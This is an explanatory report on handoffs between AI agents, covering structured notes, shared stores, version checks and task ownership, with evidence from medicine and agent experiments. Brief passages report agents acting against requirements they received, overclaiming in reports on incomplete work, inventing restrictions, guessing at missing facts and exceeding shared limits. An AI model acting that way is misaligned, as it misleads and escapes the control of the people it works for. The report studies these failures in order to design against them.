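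Read-back between agents also serves a different purpose, which is to catch misreadings. Doctors mishear numbers, but a text message normally reaches an agent exactly as the sender wrote it. If the buyer restates the planner's note as "order now, approval to follow", the planner can correct it before the buyer spends any money. A correct restatement is weaker evidence that the buyer will wait for approval, because agents in some of Xu and colleagues' teams seem to have received a requirement intact and acted against it anyway.

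A system that has kept the sending agent's full history can restart that agent days later and ask it a question. A hospital can't easily do the same once the outgoing doctor has gone home. Compaction removes this option unless the system stores the original history elsewhere.

### Training and habits

Agarwala and Lane-Fall warn that a checklist addresses only one function of a handoff, the exchange of information. Successful programmes also specify who takes part and protect participants from distraction. Cooper and Kamdar think the process and the culture behind it probably matter more than the list of items.

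One programme for children moving from heart surgery to intensive care borrowed ideas from Formula 1 pit stops. Staff moved the equipment first and talked afterwards, so nobody had to listen while connecting a ventilator. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the receiving team then discussed what might go wrong and how the child should recover. Technical errors fell by 42% and omissions by 49%. A template copied from that programme would include the discussion topics but leave out the pause that let people listen.

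Persuading staff to follow a new process can also take a lot of work. Patient Safety Solutions' *Yet Another Handoff* (2015) describes a children's hospital in Cincinnati where supervising anaesthetists often handed over in a corridor or by phone, so the staff with the patient didn't hear them. A new process required them to hand over in the operating room and use a checklist. Anyone who didn't comply got an email and then a phone call asking why. Full compliance rose from 20% to 100%.

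Software can reproduce these parts fairly easily. A program can reject an incomplete note, make the agents finish one step before starting the next, and delay a handoff until the ordering account has confirmed or cancelled an order. It can run these checks without reminders, whereas the senior hospital doctors in Kapuria and colleagues' pilot used their form less than half the time. But a program that only checks for text in every field will also accept "no concerns" from an agent that hasn't looked for any.

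Skill at handoffs is harder to reproduce in AI agents. In a small pilot that Patient Safety Solutions describes, ten trainee anaesthetists practised simulated handoffs with a checklist. Their rate of omissions and errors fell from 29.7% to 16.8%, and it was 13.2% a year later among the seven who returned. Most AI agents don't learn from practice like this, because each new run starts from the same model. A developer has to put the lesson into the instructions or train the model on it. Instructions may not be enough, since Liu's special requests for better notes mostly didn't help.

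### Medical protocols tested on agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of I-PASS, SBAR or clinical read-back in handoffs between AI agents. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites the nine-hospital I-PASS study and a review of SBAR, but it concerns handovers between people and AI. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies notes passed between agents, comparing free text with a sectioned template and a typed schema, neither of which is a medical format.

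The method in *AgentAsk* is probably the most similar to read-back. It monitors each transfer between agents and adds a short clarifying question when it detects a problem. This should use less time and computing than restating every message, but it depends on detecting the problem, whereas a doctor who uses read-back restates the main points even when nothing seems wrong.

*GenCoord* (2026) describes a more formal exchange for pairs of agents that each hold private information. One agent proposes a list of tasks for both of them. A controlling program treats the agreement as settled only after the other agent accepts the proposal or submits a matching one. Accepting is like a doctor saying "got it", which doesn't show what the doctor understood. Submitting a matching list is closer to read-back because the program can compare the two versions.

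Neither method includes the rest of I-PASS, such as the severity label or the plan for what to do if something goes wrong. Even if both work well, they can't show whether the medical format would help agents.

### What carries over from medicine

Experiments on agents show that they lose information at handoffs, and the medical evidence adds little to this. It is more useful for showing what the receiver of a handoff needs. The night shift that checked Mrs Smith's blood results needed to know why the day shift was worried, and the on-call anaesthetist needed a reason to open the chart. Neither failure depended on anyone mishearing a fact, so agents are likely to fail in similar ways.

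The 30% fall in preventable harm in the nine-hospital study is not a sound basis for forecasting how much AI agents would benefit. That fall followed a programme that combined a new handover format with training and supervision. A template for agents would include only part of that programme and would be used under different conditions.

Developers can measure the effect of a handoff directly, because they can run the same task many times. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) uses 500 programming tasks in which one model starts the work and another continues from the partly edited files. The pairs include Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The experimenters fix the switch points before the runs begin, so a run that starts to go badly can't trigger an earlier handoff. This avoids one likely source of confounding in the Ontario study.

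That design changes the model as well as the agent, so a test of a medical format should use the same model on both sides of the handoff. The company could run the laptop purchase several hundred times in a copy of its ordering system. It would randomly assign each run a free-text note or an I-PASS-style note of the same length, with read-back as a separate condition, and count how many orders went out before finance approved them.

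## Structured handoff notes between AI agents

Hospital staff can choose whether to use a handoff form, but with AI agents, the developer decides what reaches the receiver. The common toolkits for building agents offer several options for this, few of which require the sender to state what the receiver most needs to know.

### What current software sends

Some software passes the whole conversation to the next agent, as OpenAI's toolkit does by default. Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems* describes a product with two options. In what it calls a handoff, the next agent sees the full history, while in a delegation, a sub-agent gets only a description of its task. Copying the history loses nothing, but the receiver has to find what matters in it. LangChain's toolkit makes developers choose which messages pass between agents. The company advises against sending a sub-agent's full conversation, because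 irrelevant reasoning may confuse the receiver and makes each call more expensive. It suggests sending a summary if the receiver needs more context.

A developer can also filter the history. Inspect, a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, has ready-made filters that remove references to tools or pass on only an agent's last message, as UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains. Filters like these select messages by type or position rather than importance, so they may drop the need for finance approval, depending on which message it was in.

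Agents built with Anthropic's toolkit hand off work in free text. By default, a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation, and the delegating agent can pass it only one piece of text. Anthropic tells developers to include in that text any file paths, error messages and decisions the sub-agent needs, but the software doesn't check that they are there. A developer or the model can instead choose a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

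Typed fields, such as the reason for a handoff in OpenAI's toolkit, are the closest of these options to a form. With some schemas, the software checks that each value has the correct type before the developer's code uses it. But OpenAI intends these fields for small items such as a log entry, and the receiving agent still gets the conversation.

Agents from different companies need a common format. Google published one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol assumes neither agent can see the other's tools, memory or plans. A task is always in one of nine states, and the protocol enforces them strictly. For example, an agent that sends a message about a completed task gets an error.

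The protocol has much looser rules for what a message contains. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message needs an identifier, a sender and some content, which can be text, a file, a link or any structured data. The message format has no dedicated field for a requirement, its source or the owner of a task. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) similarly reports that agent protocols in general had no standard way to set a budget, a deadline or a test of success for delegated work. Two companies could send such fields through A2A, but they would have to design and agree on them first.

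### A complete form can still be wrong

A schema can require that a note's "approved by" field be filled in, but it can't verify that the person named there approved anything.

*Facts Without Rules* shows how much depends on the content of a handoff note. In its office scenarios, one agent summarises a conversation that includes private facts, and another agent writes something for a wider audience. Adding a field that listed exactly who may see each private fact reduced leaks to 0 of 48 runs on both main models. The experimenters had filled in that field from the correct answers. When they entered the wrong audiences, private facts leaked in 44 of 48 runs, as often as with no restriction. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Facts Without Rules* also found that a typed format alone did not reliably prevent more leaks than free text.

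Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried to make the content itself easier to check. In their system, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the user's request and adds a condition that a program can test. For the laptops, the quotation might be "no more than 900 euros each" and the condition might be that the price is at most 900 euros. A program discards any requirement whose quotation doesn't appear in the request, and later tests the final decision against every condition.

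In runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%. With a correct list in place of the orchestrator's, no system-approved decision broke a requirement, so the remaining errors came from the orchestrator's reading of the request. The quotation check can catch an invented requirement, but not a missing one or a condition that misstates its quotation.

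The extra structure did not always help. With two other small models, when nobody tampered with the messages, decisions broke requirements more often under this system than with an ordinary structured note (11.1% against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%). Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences were due to chance.

### Taking over interrupted programming work

KC and Budathoki compared structured notes with the alternatives. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and had the model Qwen3.6-27B start each one. They interrupted it after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and, where a test failed, after its next change. This produced 181 handoff points. Three open models of similar size (Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral) then continued from each point under four conditions, for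 a total of 2,172 runs.

The structured note had 14 fields. A program used the logs to fill in seven, including the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model wrote the other seven, including the work completed, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action. All receivers were told to treat the original task as the authority on requirements and to verify the sender's claims.

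The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps, where a step is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| What the receiver got besides the task and files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 steps | 42.5%, 49 steps | 34.3%, 175 steps |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps |
| Free summary | 51.4%, 53 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps |
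| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Giving receivers any information about the earlier work cut their median number of steps by 20% to 59% and the total amount of text they processed by 42% to 63%. Even the full log reduced the total text, despite its far longer opening prompt, because a receiver that has only the files spends many steps rereading code and repeating tests. The figures exclude the work of writing the notes, so the notes' real savings are somewhat smaller.

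Solve rates rose less, and less evenly. The full log raised them by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for all three receivers, while the gains from notes were significant only for Devstral.

Most of Devstral's gain came from preserving code that already worked. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the code already solved the task, and the receiver only had to keep it working. Devstral did so 77% of the time with the files alone, 93% with structured notes and 98% with free summaries. With free summaries it solved a net 17 more tasks than with files alone, and 13 of those were tasks Qwen had already finished. On the 110 tasks that still needed completing, no receiver solved more than 28.2% under any condition, and both kinds of note slightly lowered Gemma's rate.

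Structured notes did not consistently beat free summaries. Receivers with a free summary needed slightly fewer steps in all three cases and solved slightly more tasks in two of them. Individual runs suggest why neither format was consistently better. In one task, only the receiver with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the fault, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the unfinished repair. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and its receiver failed while the receivers with the log or the free summary succeeded.

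KC and Budathoki still see an advantage in fixed fields, because people and programs can inspect and filter them more easily. That argument is reasonable, although their experiment didn't measure this advantage. The full log also becomes impractical on longer jobs. Even in their experiment, one opening prompt reached 471,000 characters.

### When a stronger or weaker model takes over

Users often switch models partway through a task, either to a stronger model when a cheap one is doing poorly or to a cheaper one to save money once the hard part seems finished. *The Handoff Tax* tested both directions with two pairs of models, each with a cheaper model and a stronger, more expensive one: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also used SWE-bench Verified, with seven switch points and 58,000 runs in total.

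The receiver always inherited the edited files. Depending on the condition, it also got the full log, a summary written by the sender, a summary it wrote itself after reading the log, or nothing else. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task, including the work before the switch.

| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
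| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full log | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Sender's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Receiver's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

(The rates for a model working alone differ between directions because each column covers only tasks that lasted until the switch.)

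A receiver stronger than the sender solved the most tasks when it got only the files, while a weaker receiver solved the fewest that way. In both pairs of models and in both directions, the difference between passing the full log and passing only the files was larger than chance would explain. A stronger model probably picks up wrong ideas from a weaker model's log, while a weaker model benefits from reasoning it could not have produced itself.

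Starting again often made more sense than any handoff to a stronger model. If Opus discarded Haiku's work at the switch point and began from the original files, the solve rate would be 79.2% at an average cost of $0.90, based on combined results from separate runs. That is better and much cheaper than continuing from Haiku's full log. For Luna and Sol, a restart costs one cent more than continuing from the files alone and solves 83.7% of tasks instead of 79.7%. The weaker models' unfinished edits therefore seem to have been a burden too. Restarting is possible here because a programmer can restore the old files, but other actions, such as a company's laptop order, are harder to undo.

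Receivers given only the files did worst in KC and Budathoki's experiment, but in *The Handoff Tax* they did best when the receiver was stronger than the sender. The most likely explanation is that KC and Budathoki's models were more evenly matched. KC and Budathoki also labelled the log as another agent's history, while the receiver in *The Handoff Tax* continued the conversation as though it were its own. But telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its solve rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so the label probably explains little of the difference between the two results.

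The type of task also matters. When Sol took over from Luna with the full log on questions that required searching the web, it recovered 96% of the difference between the two models' scores. Useful documents found by one model remain useful to another, which suggests that a handoff note should keep observations separate from the sender's conclusions, so that a stronger receiver can use the evidence without adopting the sender's mistakes.

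### The laptop order as a structured note

Suppose the planner has chosen an offer and asked finance for approval, and now hands the laptop purchase to the buyer. A structured note could look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Buy 40 laptops for at most 36,000 euros in total (office manager's request, Monday) | The order grows to include something nobody asked for, such as a support contract |
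| Verified facts, with sources | Supplier A charges 870 euros each for an order of 40, until Friday (quote 118) | The buyer relies on an old price, or on one for a different quantity |
| Binding requirements | **Do not order yet.** Finance has not approved the spending, and only finance can. Until it does, hold the order and ask finance. Pay no more than 900 euros each. Buy nothing from the barred supplier. | A requirement disappears or becomes a passing remark |
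| Actions done | Planner asked finance for approval on Tuesday (message 52). No order placed as of Tuesday, 4 p.m. (ordering account). | An agent repeats the request or places a second order |
| Open tasks, with owners | Planner: get an answer from finance. Buyer: check who owns supplier A, order once finance approves, and answer the supplier's questions until delivery. | Two agents do the same task, or nobody does it |
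| Uncertainties | Supplier A may be the barred firm under a new name. Nobody has checked. | The buyer assumes that another agent has checked |
| Link to the record | Original request, both earlier notes and the full logs | The buyer can't recover something the note leaves out |

The planner should leave part of this to a program, which can copy the goal and the requirements from the original request. The stop instruction comes first because restoring such a label was enough to stop forbidden actions in Sun and colleagues' experiment. It should also be explicit. In *Facts Without Rules*, a vague instruction such as "use discretion" let private facts through in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, while explicit restrictions kept leaks below 15%.

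A program should also fill in the completed actions from the ordering account and the message log, because an agent's report of its own work can be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared what six models read during a review with what they reported covering. The models read more of the material when they delegated part of the work to sub-agents, but their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

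Each fact in a handoff note needs a source because the receiver can't otherwise judge how far to trust it. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* points out that a free-form summary doesn't distinguish a statement that the system's records confirm from one that rests on someone's memory or that the records contradict. "Supplier A charges 870 euros" looks the same in all three cases, but a buyer who also has the quote number can check it.

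Requirements need sources for the same reason. Chu found restrictions that the record did not support in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, more often than invented approvals. An invented restriction could leave the buyer waiting for a permission that nobody requires, though Chu's evidence that these restrictions change what the next agent does is weak. If each requirement includes a quotation and a link, the buyer can check whether it is real.

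The planner has to fill in the uncertainties itself, because a program can't determine what they are. A developer could require the buyer to open the linked record before placing any large order, and could then check the log to confirm that it did.

### Read-back and questions

Before it acts, the buyer can restate the note to the planner in its own words:

> You are waiting for finance's answer. Meanwhile, I'll check who owns supplier A. I'll order 40 laptops at 870 euros each once finance approves and I know who the owner is. The quote expires on Friday. Who will ask for a new one if finance answers after that?

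The planner compares this with what it meant and corrects any misreading. A program can compare fixed items, such as the quantity and the price, with less compute and probably more reliably than another model.

The question at the end can also reveal what an accurate note leaves out. The planner's note assigns nobody to renew the quote, and checking that the two versions match would not expose this. The gap becomes apparent only when the buyer works through what it will have to do. A developer could therefore ask every receiver to name the next action, the condition that could stop it and any information it would need if the plan failed.

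Current software can support these exchanges. An A2A task can enter an "input required" state, in which it waits for a reply. In Anthropic's toolkit, the delegating agent can resume most kinds of sub-agent with their full history and ask what a report meant. The built-in Explore agent is an exception because it runs only once.

Agents sometimes ask for missing information even when no formal step requires it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents with different company roles and found that many delegated requests lacked information the receiver needed. The receiver then either asked for clarification or stalled. A receiver that guesses and continues may do more damage than one that stalls, because a stall is visible. Requiring receivers to ask a question before their first action would help most in that case.

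Nobody seems to have measured what read-back adds to a handoff between agents, or tested the medical formats that include it. Each read-back adds at least one message in each direction, and the sender's context has to remain available. That is worth doing before an order for 36,000 euros, but perhaps not before a web search that the receiver can repeat in a minute.

### Facts the sender has not worked out

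The evidence for structured notes is strongest where the sender already has the information. A required field prompts the sender to include an item it might have forgotten, and a list of completed work saves the receiver from repeating that work. KC and Budathoki found savings of this kind, although free-form summaries produced them just as well.

Liu points out that KC and Budathoki studied a single handoff of a task whose specification everyone could read. Liu's own agents worked in chains, in worlds with hidden rules, and had to discover the rules before they could pass them on. A ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help them.

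The laptop note has the same limit. A planner that mistakes a supplier's surcharge on large orders for a general price rise will record the higher price as a verified fact and leave the uncertainty field empty. Every entry will have a source, and the form will be complete. The note can still help a later agent if it gives the quantity and date of each quote, but no field can make the planner suspect that the price depends on order size.

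## Shared state in place of messages

A handoff note contains only what its sender chose to write. Agents can instead read and write a common store, called shared state, which holds the facts, files and task statuses they all need. In the laptop purchase, the intake agent would record the missing approval there once, and the buyer would read that entry directly, even if the researcher and the planner had left it out of their notes.

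### Four kinds of store

**A blackboard.** The idea is much older than language models. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe a program from the 1970s that recognised spoken questions about computer science papers. It had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly. Its parts were independent programs called knowledge sources, which never called one another. Each one wrote its guesses, or hypotheses, on a shared database called the blackboard. The system ran in a cycle:

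1. A scheduler ranked the waiting programs and ran the one with the highest priority.
2. That program added or changed hypotheses on the blackboard.
3. A monitor detected the change and queued every program that had registered an interest in changes of that kind.

One program cut the sound of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" into segments. This triggered a second program to propose syllables, which triggered a third to look up words that contained them. The third program typically proposed about 50 words at each syllable position, and these competing words stayed on the board while other programs gathered evidence for or against them.

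Each hypothesis had a credibility rating and links to the hypotheses that had suggested it, so a reader could see what it was based on. But as *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* (Fennell and Lesser, 1975) explains, the board held only current values. A program that needed earlier values had to rely on a separate list of changes.

Recent versions replace the knowledge sources with language models. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the board, and two of them are assigned to resolve contradictions and clean up entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives each entry an author, a time and a confidence score, and resolves conflicts in favor of the entry with the higher score. That rule is risky because a language model can be confident even when it is wrong.

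Agents can work on the same documents or code through shared files or a repository. An ordinary file shows its current content and usually the time of the last change, but not its earlier content. A repository with version control also keeps each saved version, with its author and date.

A **typed state object** holds named fields that accept only certain values. For example, "finance approval" might be "not requested", "requested", "granted" or "refused". Such a field is easy to check, but a new value replaces the old one, and nothing shows who changed it unless the developer adds further fields. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit that keeps such fields, including the agent's status, alongside a permanent log of everything the agent did.

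In an **append-only log**, agents add entries but never change old ones, and a program works out the current state by reading the entries in order. If the log shows a budget of 36,000 euros and then an order for 22,000, the program calculates that 14,000 is left. In *L3M* (2026), each entry has a number and a time accurate to the millisecond, and a single process writes them all, so their order is always clear. *ESAA* (2026) replays the log and compares the result with the stored state to detect any differences.

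Logs preserve the most information about who wrote what and when. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) includes an example in which a reader can trace an investment memo back through every step to the original goal. A log like this would have helped with the support contract that nobody could trace to a request, but only if the request had reached the log.

### A lost update

Suppose the company splits its purchase into two orders, because the supplier charges more for orders of more than 30 laptops. Buyer A will order 25 laptops and buyer B 15, at 880 euros each. The store contains one number, the remaining budget.

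| Step | No version check | With a version check |
|---|---|---|
| Both buyers read the budget | 36,000 | 36,000, version 1 |
| A commits 22,000 | A writes 14,000 | A writes 14,000 on condition that the version is still 1. The store accepts, and the version becomes 2. |
| B commits 13,200 | B writes 22,800 | B tries to write 22,800 on the same condition. The store refuses and returns 14,000, version 2. |
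| Result | 22,800, and A's write is gone | B subtracts again and writes 800, version 3 |

The buyers have committed 35,200 euros, so 800 is left. Without the check, the store shows 22,800 left, and a third agent could spend 20,000 on monitors without breaking any rule it can see. According to *S-Bus* (2026), three common toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no rules about which agent may write to shared text, so they don't prevent this.

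Each buyer has to update the budget before it places its order. If it orders first, a refused write comes too late.

A refusal is more useful if it includes what changed. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) keeps a version number for each file in a shared repository. When it rejects a write, it returns the current file and a list of the changes since the agent last read it. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

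A lock is the main alternative. Buyer A would lock the budget before reading it, and B would have to wait. Hearsay-II offered both methods. A program could lock part of the blackboard, or mark the entries it relied on, keep working, and check just before writing whether any had changed. Fennell and Lesser found that locks needed less computing but made programs wait more. In a simulation with locks and 16 processors, the system used only about four processors effectively.

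Language models can take minutes to decide something, so a lock can keep other agents waiting for a long time. Version checks avoid this wait, but when one fails, the agent has to redo work the company has paid for. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks when that wasted work would cost more than the waiting.

A version check can also be stricter than necessary. The budget covers B's order as long as at least 13,200 euros is left, even if the amount has changed since B read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes three checks: whether anything has changed, whether the items an agent read have changed, and whether the condition for the action still holds.

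Version checks cover only the reads that the software records. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that one system, which used agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they had read, missed 74% of their reads on programming tasks. A read can also go unchecked when one agent hands work to another. In an experiment in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, one agent read a support ticket and passed on its decision before the ticket changed. The first agent had written nothing to the store, so no check ran, and the next agent acted on outdated information. The same would happen if the planner read a price from the store and sent it to the buyer in a note, and the price then changed.

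### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) examines two ways agents can each act reasonably and still produce a bad result together.

In the first, two situations look the same to the agents but require different actions. Suppose the entry in the store is "approval requested" and the supplier's quote expires tonight. The buyer must order today if finance has approved, and must not order if finance has refused. The buyer sees the same entry in both cases, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them.

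According to Heng, an agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for everything it might observe, at least one action is valid in every situation that fits the observation. For example, if the buyer is allowed to hold the order in either case, it can safely do so without knowing which case applies. This is one reason a requirement should come with a permitted fallback.

If k situations look alike to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, the agent can't guarantee a success rate above 1/k, even by choosing at random. It chooses each action with the same probability in all k situations, so its chances of success across them add up to at most 1, and the lowest is at most 1/k. Discussion among agents doesn't help unless one of them has seen something that distinguishes the situations.

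Heng tested this with logs of 60 changes to a shared setting, asking GPT-6 Sol to name the current version. The model succeeded in all 40 tasks when it could see the last change. When that change was hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model succeeded in 12 to 17 tasks, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a reviewer or took a vote. Adding one sentence that stated the current version restored the score to 40. The task design roughly guaranteed these results, so another model's errors are more informative. In a follow-up, Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly assumed that the hidden change had made no difference, and was wrong in 76 of 80 tasks. An agent that lacks a fact may guess instead of reporting that the fact is missing.

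In the second kind of failure, the agents' views agree wherever they overlap, but no possible situation fits all of them. Suppose agents A and B must use the same delivery date, and so must B and C, but A and C must use different dates. Any two of these rules can hold together, but not all three. Checking agents in pairs is enough if they form a chain or all deal with one hub, but can fail if their connections form a loop.

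A shared budget fails for a related reason. If 10 units are left and two agents each spend 6, they overspend by 2, even though each purchase alone was within the budget. Heng argues that such a limit needs an owner, meaning a mechanism that can refuse an action, such as a program that tracks the total. Alternatively, the company can give each agent its own quota.

The test of this used a task in which a team could run at most 20 commands in total:

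| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Program that refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quota for each role | 0 of 5 |

Showing the count lowered the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but that was not enough. The team's average progress on the task did not fall when the program enforced the limit. These results come from small samples with one model and one task. The budget argument explains only why agents exceed the limit when they don't know what the others are doing. Some agents may have ignored a limit they could see, and enforcement would stop them too.

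An earlier version of the safeguard made no difference because it counted something other than the commands that mattered. Similarly, a company can limit its number of orders without limiting its spending.

Heng also planted faults in customer-service tasks for a phone company. When a figure changed after the agent had read it, checks on the company's current rules let the agent act on the old figure in all 10 runs. A check on everything the agent had read prevented this every time. Ordinary tools should do as well as Heng's system wherever they already track the right information, and in several of the studies they did.

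### Shared stores compared with messages

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared messages with shared state directly. It split the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among teams of 2 to 100 agents. Every agent had to submit the answer to the whole problem. Across 1,620 runs, the agents used direct messages, broadcasts to everyone or shared files. The table shows the average share of agents that submitted the right answer.

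| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that shared files did worse in most cases, even though agents exchanged about as much information. This is clearest for DeepSeek. For the other two models, shared files did better than broadcasts and worse only than direct messages. All three are open models that are much weaker than the best current ones.

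Splitting the data hurt performance more than the choice of channel did. GPT-OSS-120B solved 80% of the hardest problems when one agent had all the data, but 41% when two agents had half each. In the runs whose logs Liu and colleagues classified, the most common failure (37%) was an agent submitting an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In one team of 100, an agent submitted after contacting 28.

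Psychologists study a similar problem in people, using "hidden profile" tasks. Everyone in a group knows some of the facts, each member also knows something the others don't, and the group can find the right answer only by combining what they know. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of people tend to repeat what most members already know and neglect what only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts these tasks for agents and compares each team with an agent that has all the facts.

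A shared store would make the rare fact available to every agent, but only if the agent that had it wrote it down. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) found that agents who could communicate freely often left out their negative results, which would have let others rule out wrong answers. A research agent that finds a supplier out of stock may likewise not record it, so another agent asks the same supplier again.

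Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what the agents already have. When *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding teams a way to message one another, the two stronger models did no better, and the weakest lost 4 to 7 points. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway. By contrast, when *Learning to Share* (2026) gave agents working in parallel a selective shared memory, they solved more tasks than agents without one and finished 8.4 minutes sooner on average.

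### False entries, crowded stores and privacy

A false entry in a shared store can mislead every agent that reads it, not just the receiver of a single note. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write claims to a shared store, then asked another agent questions it had to answer from the store alone. If the store contained one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the agent repeated the claim in 97 to 99% of tests, depending on the model.

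This is partly because the test gave the agent no other source. When a true claim appeared alongside the false one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of tests, though it often gave both. Keeping conflicting entries side by side, as Hearsay-II did, is therefore safer than letting the latest or most confidently stated one replace the rest.

Filtering claims before they enter the store is difficult. Li and colleagues tried requiring two independent sources for each claim, using software to discount copies. This rule let in 12 to 31% of the false claims but only 5 to 13% of the true ones, and a reworded copy often passed as a second source. Accepting only claims from official sources worked better, but this advantage disappeared when the experimenters labelled a false claim as official. In the laptop purchase, "supplier approved" would pass such a filter if it appeared to come from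 the purchasing department.

Checking for relevance doesn't catch false claims either. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false date is just as relevant and recent as the true one, and recommends checking each claim against its source text.

A store that accepts everything can also grow too large for an agent to read. Heng simulated purchasing projects with about a dozen fields and looked for a set of fields sufficient to judge every purchase. A program found one at 28% of the cost of sharing all the fields, but the right set changed whenever the company changed its rules. If the program kept the old fields after the company required a new approval, it either allowed forbidden purchases or blocked permitted ones. The projects were small enough for a program to check every possible case, which would not be feasible in a real office.

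Privacy also limits the use of shared state. If the supplier's agent could read the store, it would learn that the company will pay up to 900 euros per laptop and would have little reason to offer 870. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether memories shared by several principals give useful answers, withhold information from people who aren't allowed to see it, and delete information on request. Designs that did well on ordinary memory tests proved brittle on these. Deletion is especially awkward for an append-only log because the log's main advantage is that nobody removes anything from it.

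### Getting the right entry read

Keeping the full record helped Liu's agents because the writer of each note received all of it. An agent that has to look things up in the record may never open the relevant part, as happened with the anaesthetist in the spinal drain case.

Even when a log is complete, the model sees only part of it. In *L3M*, a program builds the model's view from the log, with summaries in place of older messages. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that never deletes records in normal operation, but at startup loads only the last 30 days of them into the fast memory that its search tools use. An approval rule from two months ago would still be on disk, but an ordinary search would probably miss it.

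Agents also don't reliably recheck something they have already read. In Heng's phone-company tasks, another planted fault silently undid a change the agent had made. Agents that received no warning nearly always treated the job as done. When a program monitored the change and sent a single notice, the agent made the change again in all 15 runs.

Hearsay-II worked the same way. When something changed, its monitor started the programs that the change was relevant to, so they did not have to check for changes themselves. In the laptop example, a program could alert the buyer when finance's entry changes and show the buyer the current requirements just before it orders.

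## Assigning responsibility when work changes hands

A shared record can show every agent that ten of the laptops are out of stock, but the supplier gets no reply unless one agent is responsible for answering. People usually settle this by asking someone to take the job and waiting for them to agree. Software can do the same if a program keeps a list of open tasks, each with one owner and a deadline.

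### Offer, acceptance and deadline

Four rules are enough to keep every listed task owned:

1. The sender offers a task, with a handoff note and a time by which the receiver has to answer. The sender still owns the task.
2. If the receiver accepts, the program makes it the owner and gives it the permissions it needs, in a single step.
3. If the receiver refuses or the time runs out, the sender keeps the task and has to get it done another way.
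4. An accepted task has a deadline of its own. If the owner misses it, the program returns the task to the sender, or to a named person if the sender's run has ended.

Suppose the planner offers the laptop order to the buyer on Tuesday at 4 p.m. and wants an answer by 4.30. The buyer restates the order, notes that it has to wait for finance approval, and accepts. The buyer is now responsible for the order until delivery and has to place it by Friday noon because the quote expires that day. The planner keeps the separate task of getting an answer from finance by Thursday. When the supplier writes about the ten missing laptops, the message goes to the buyer.

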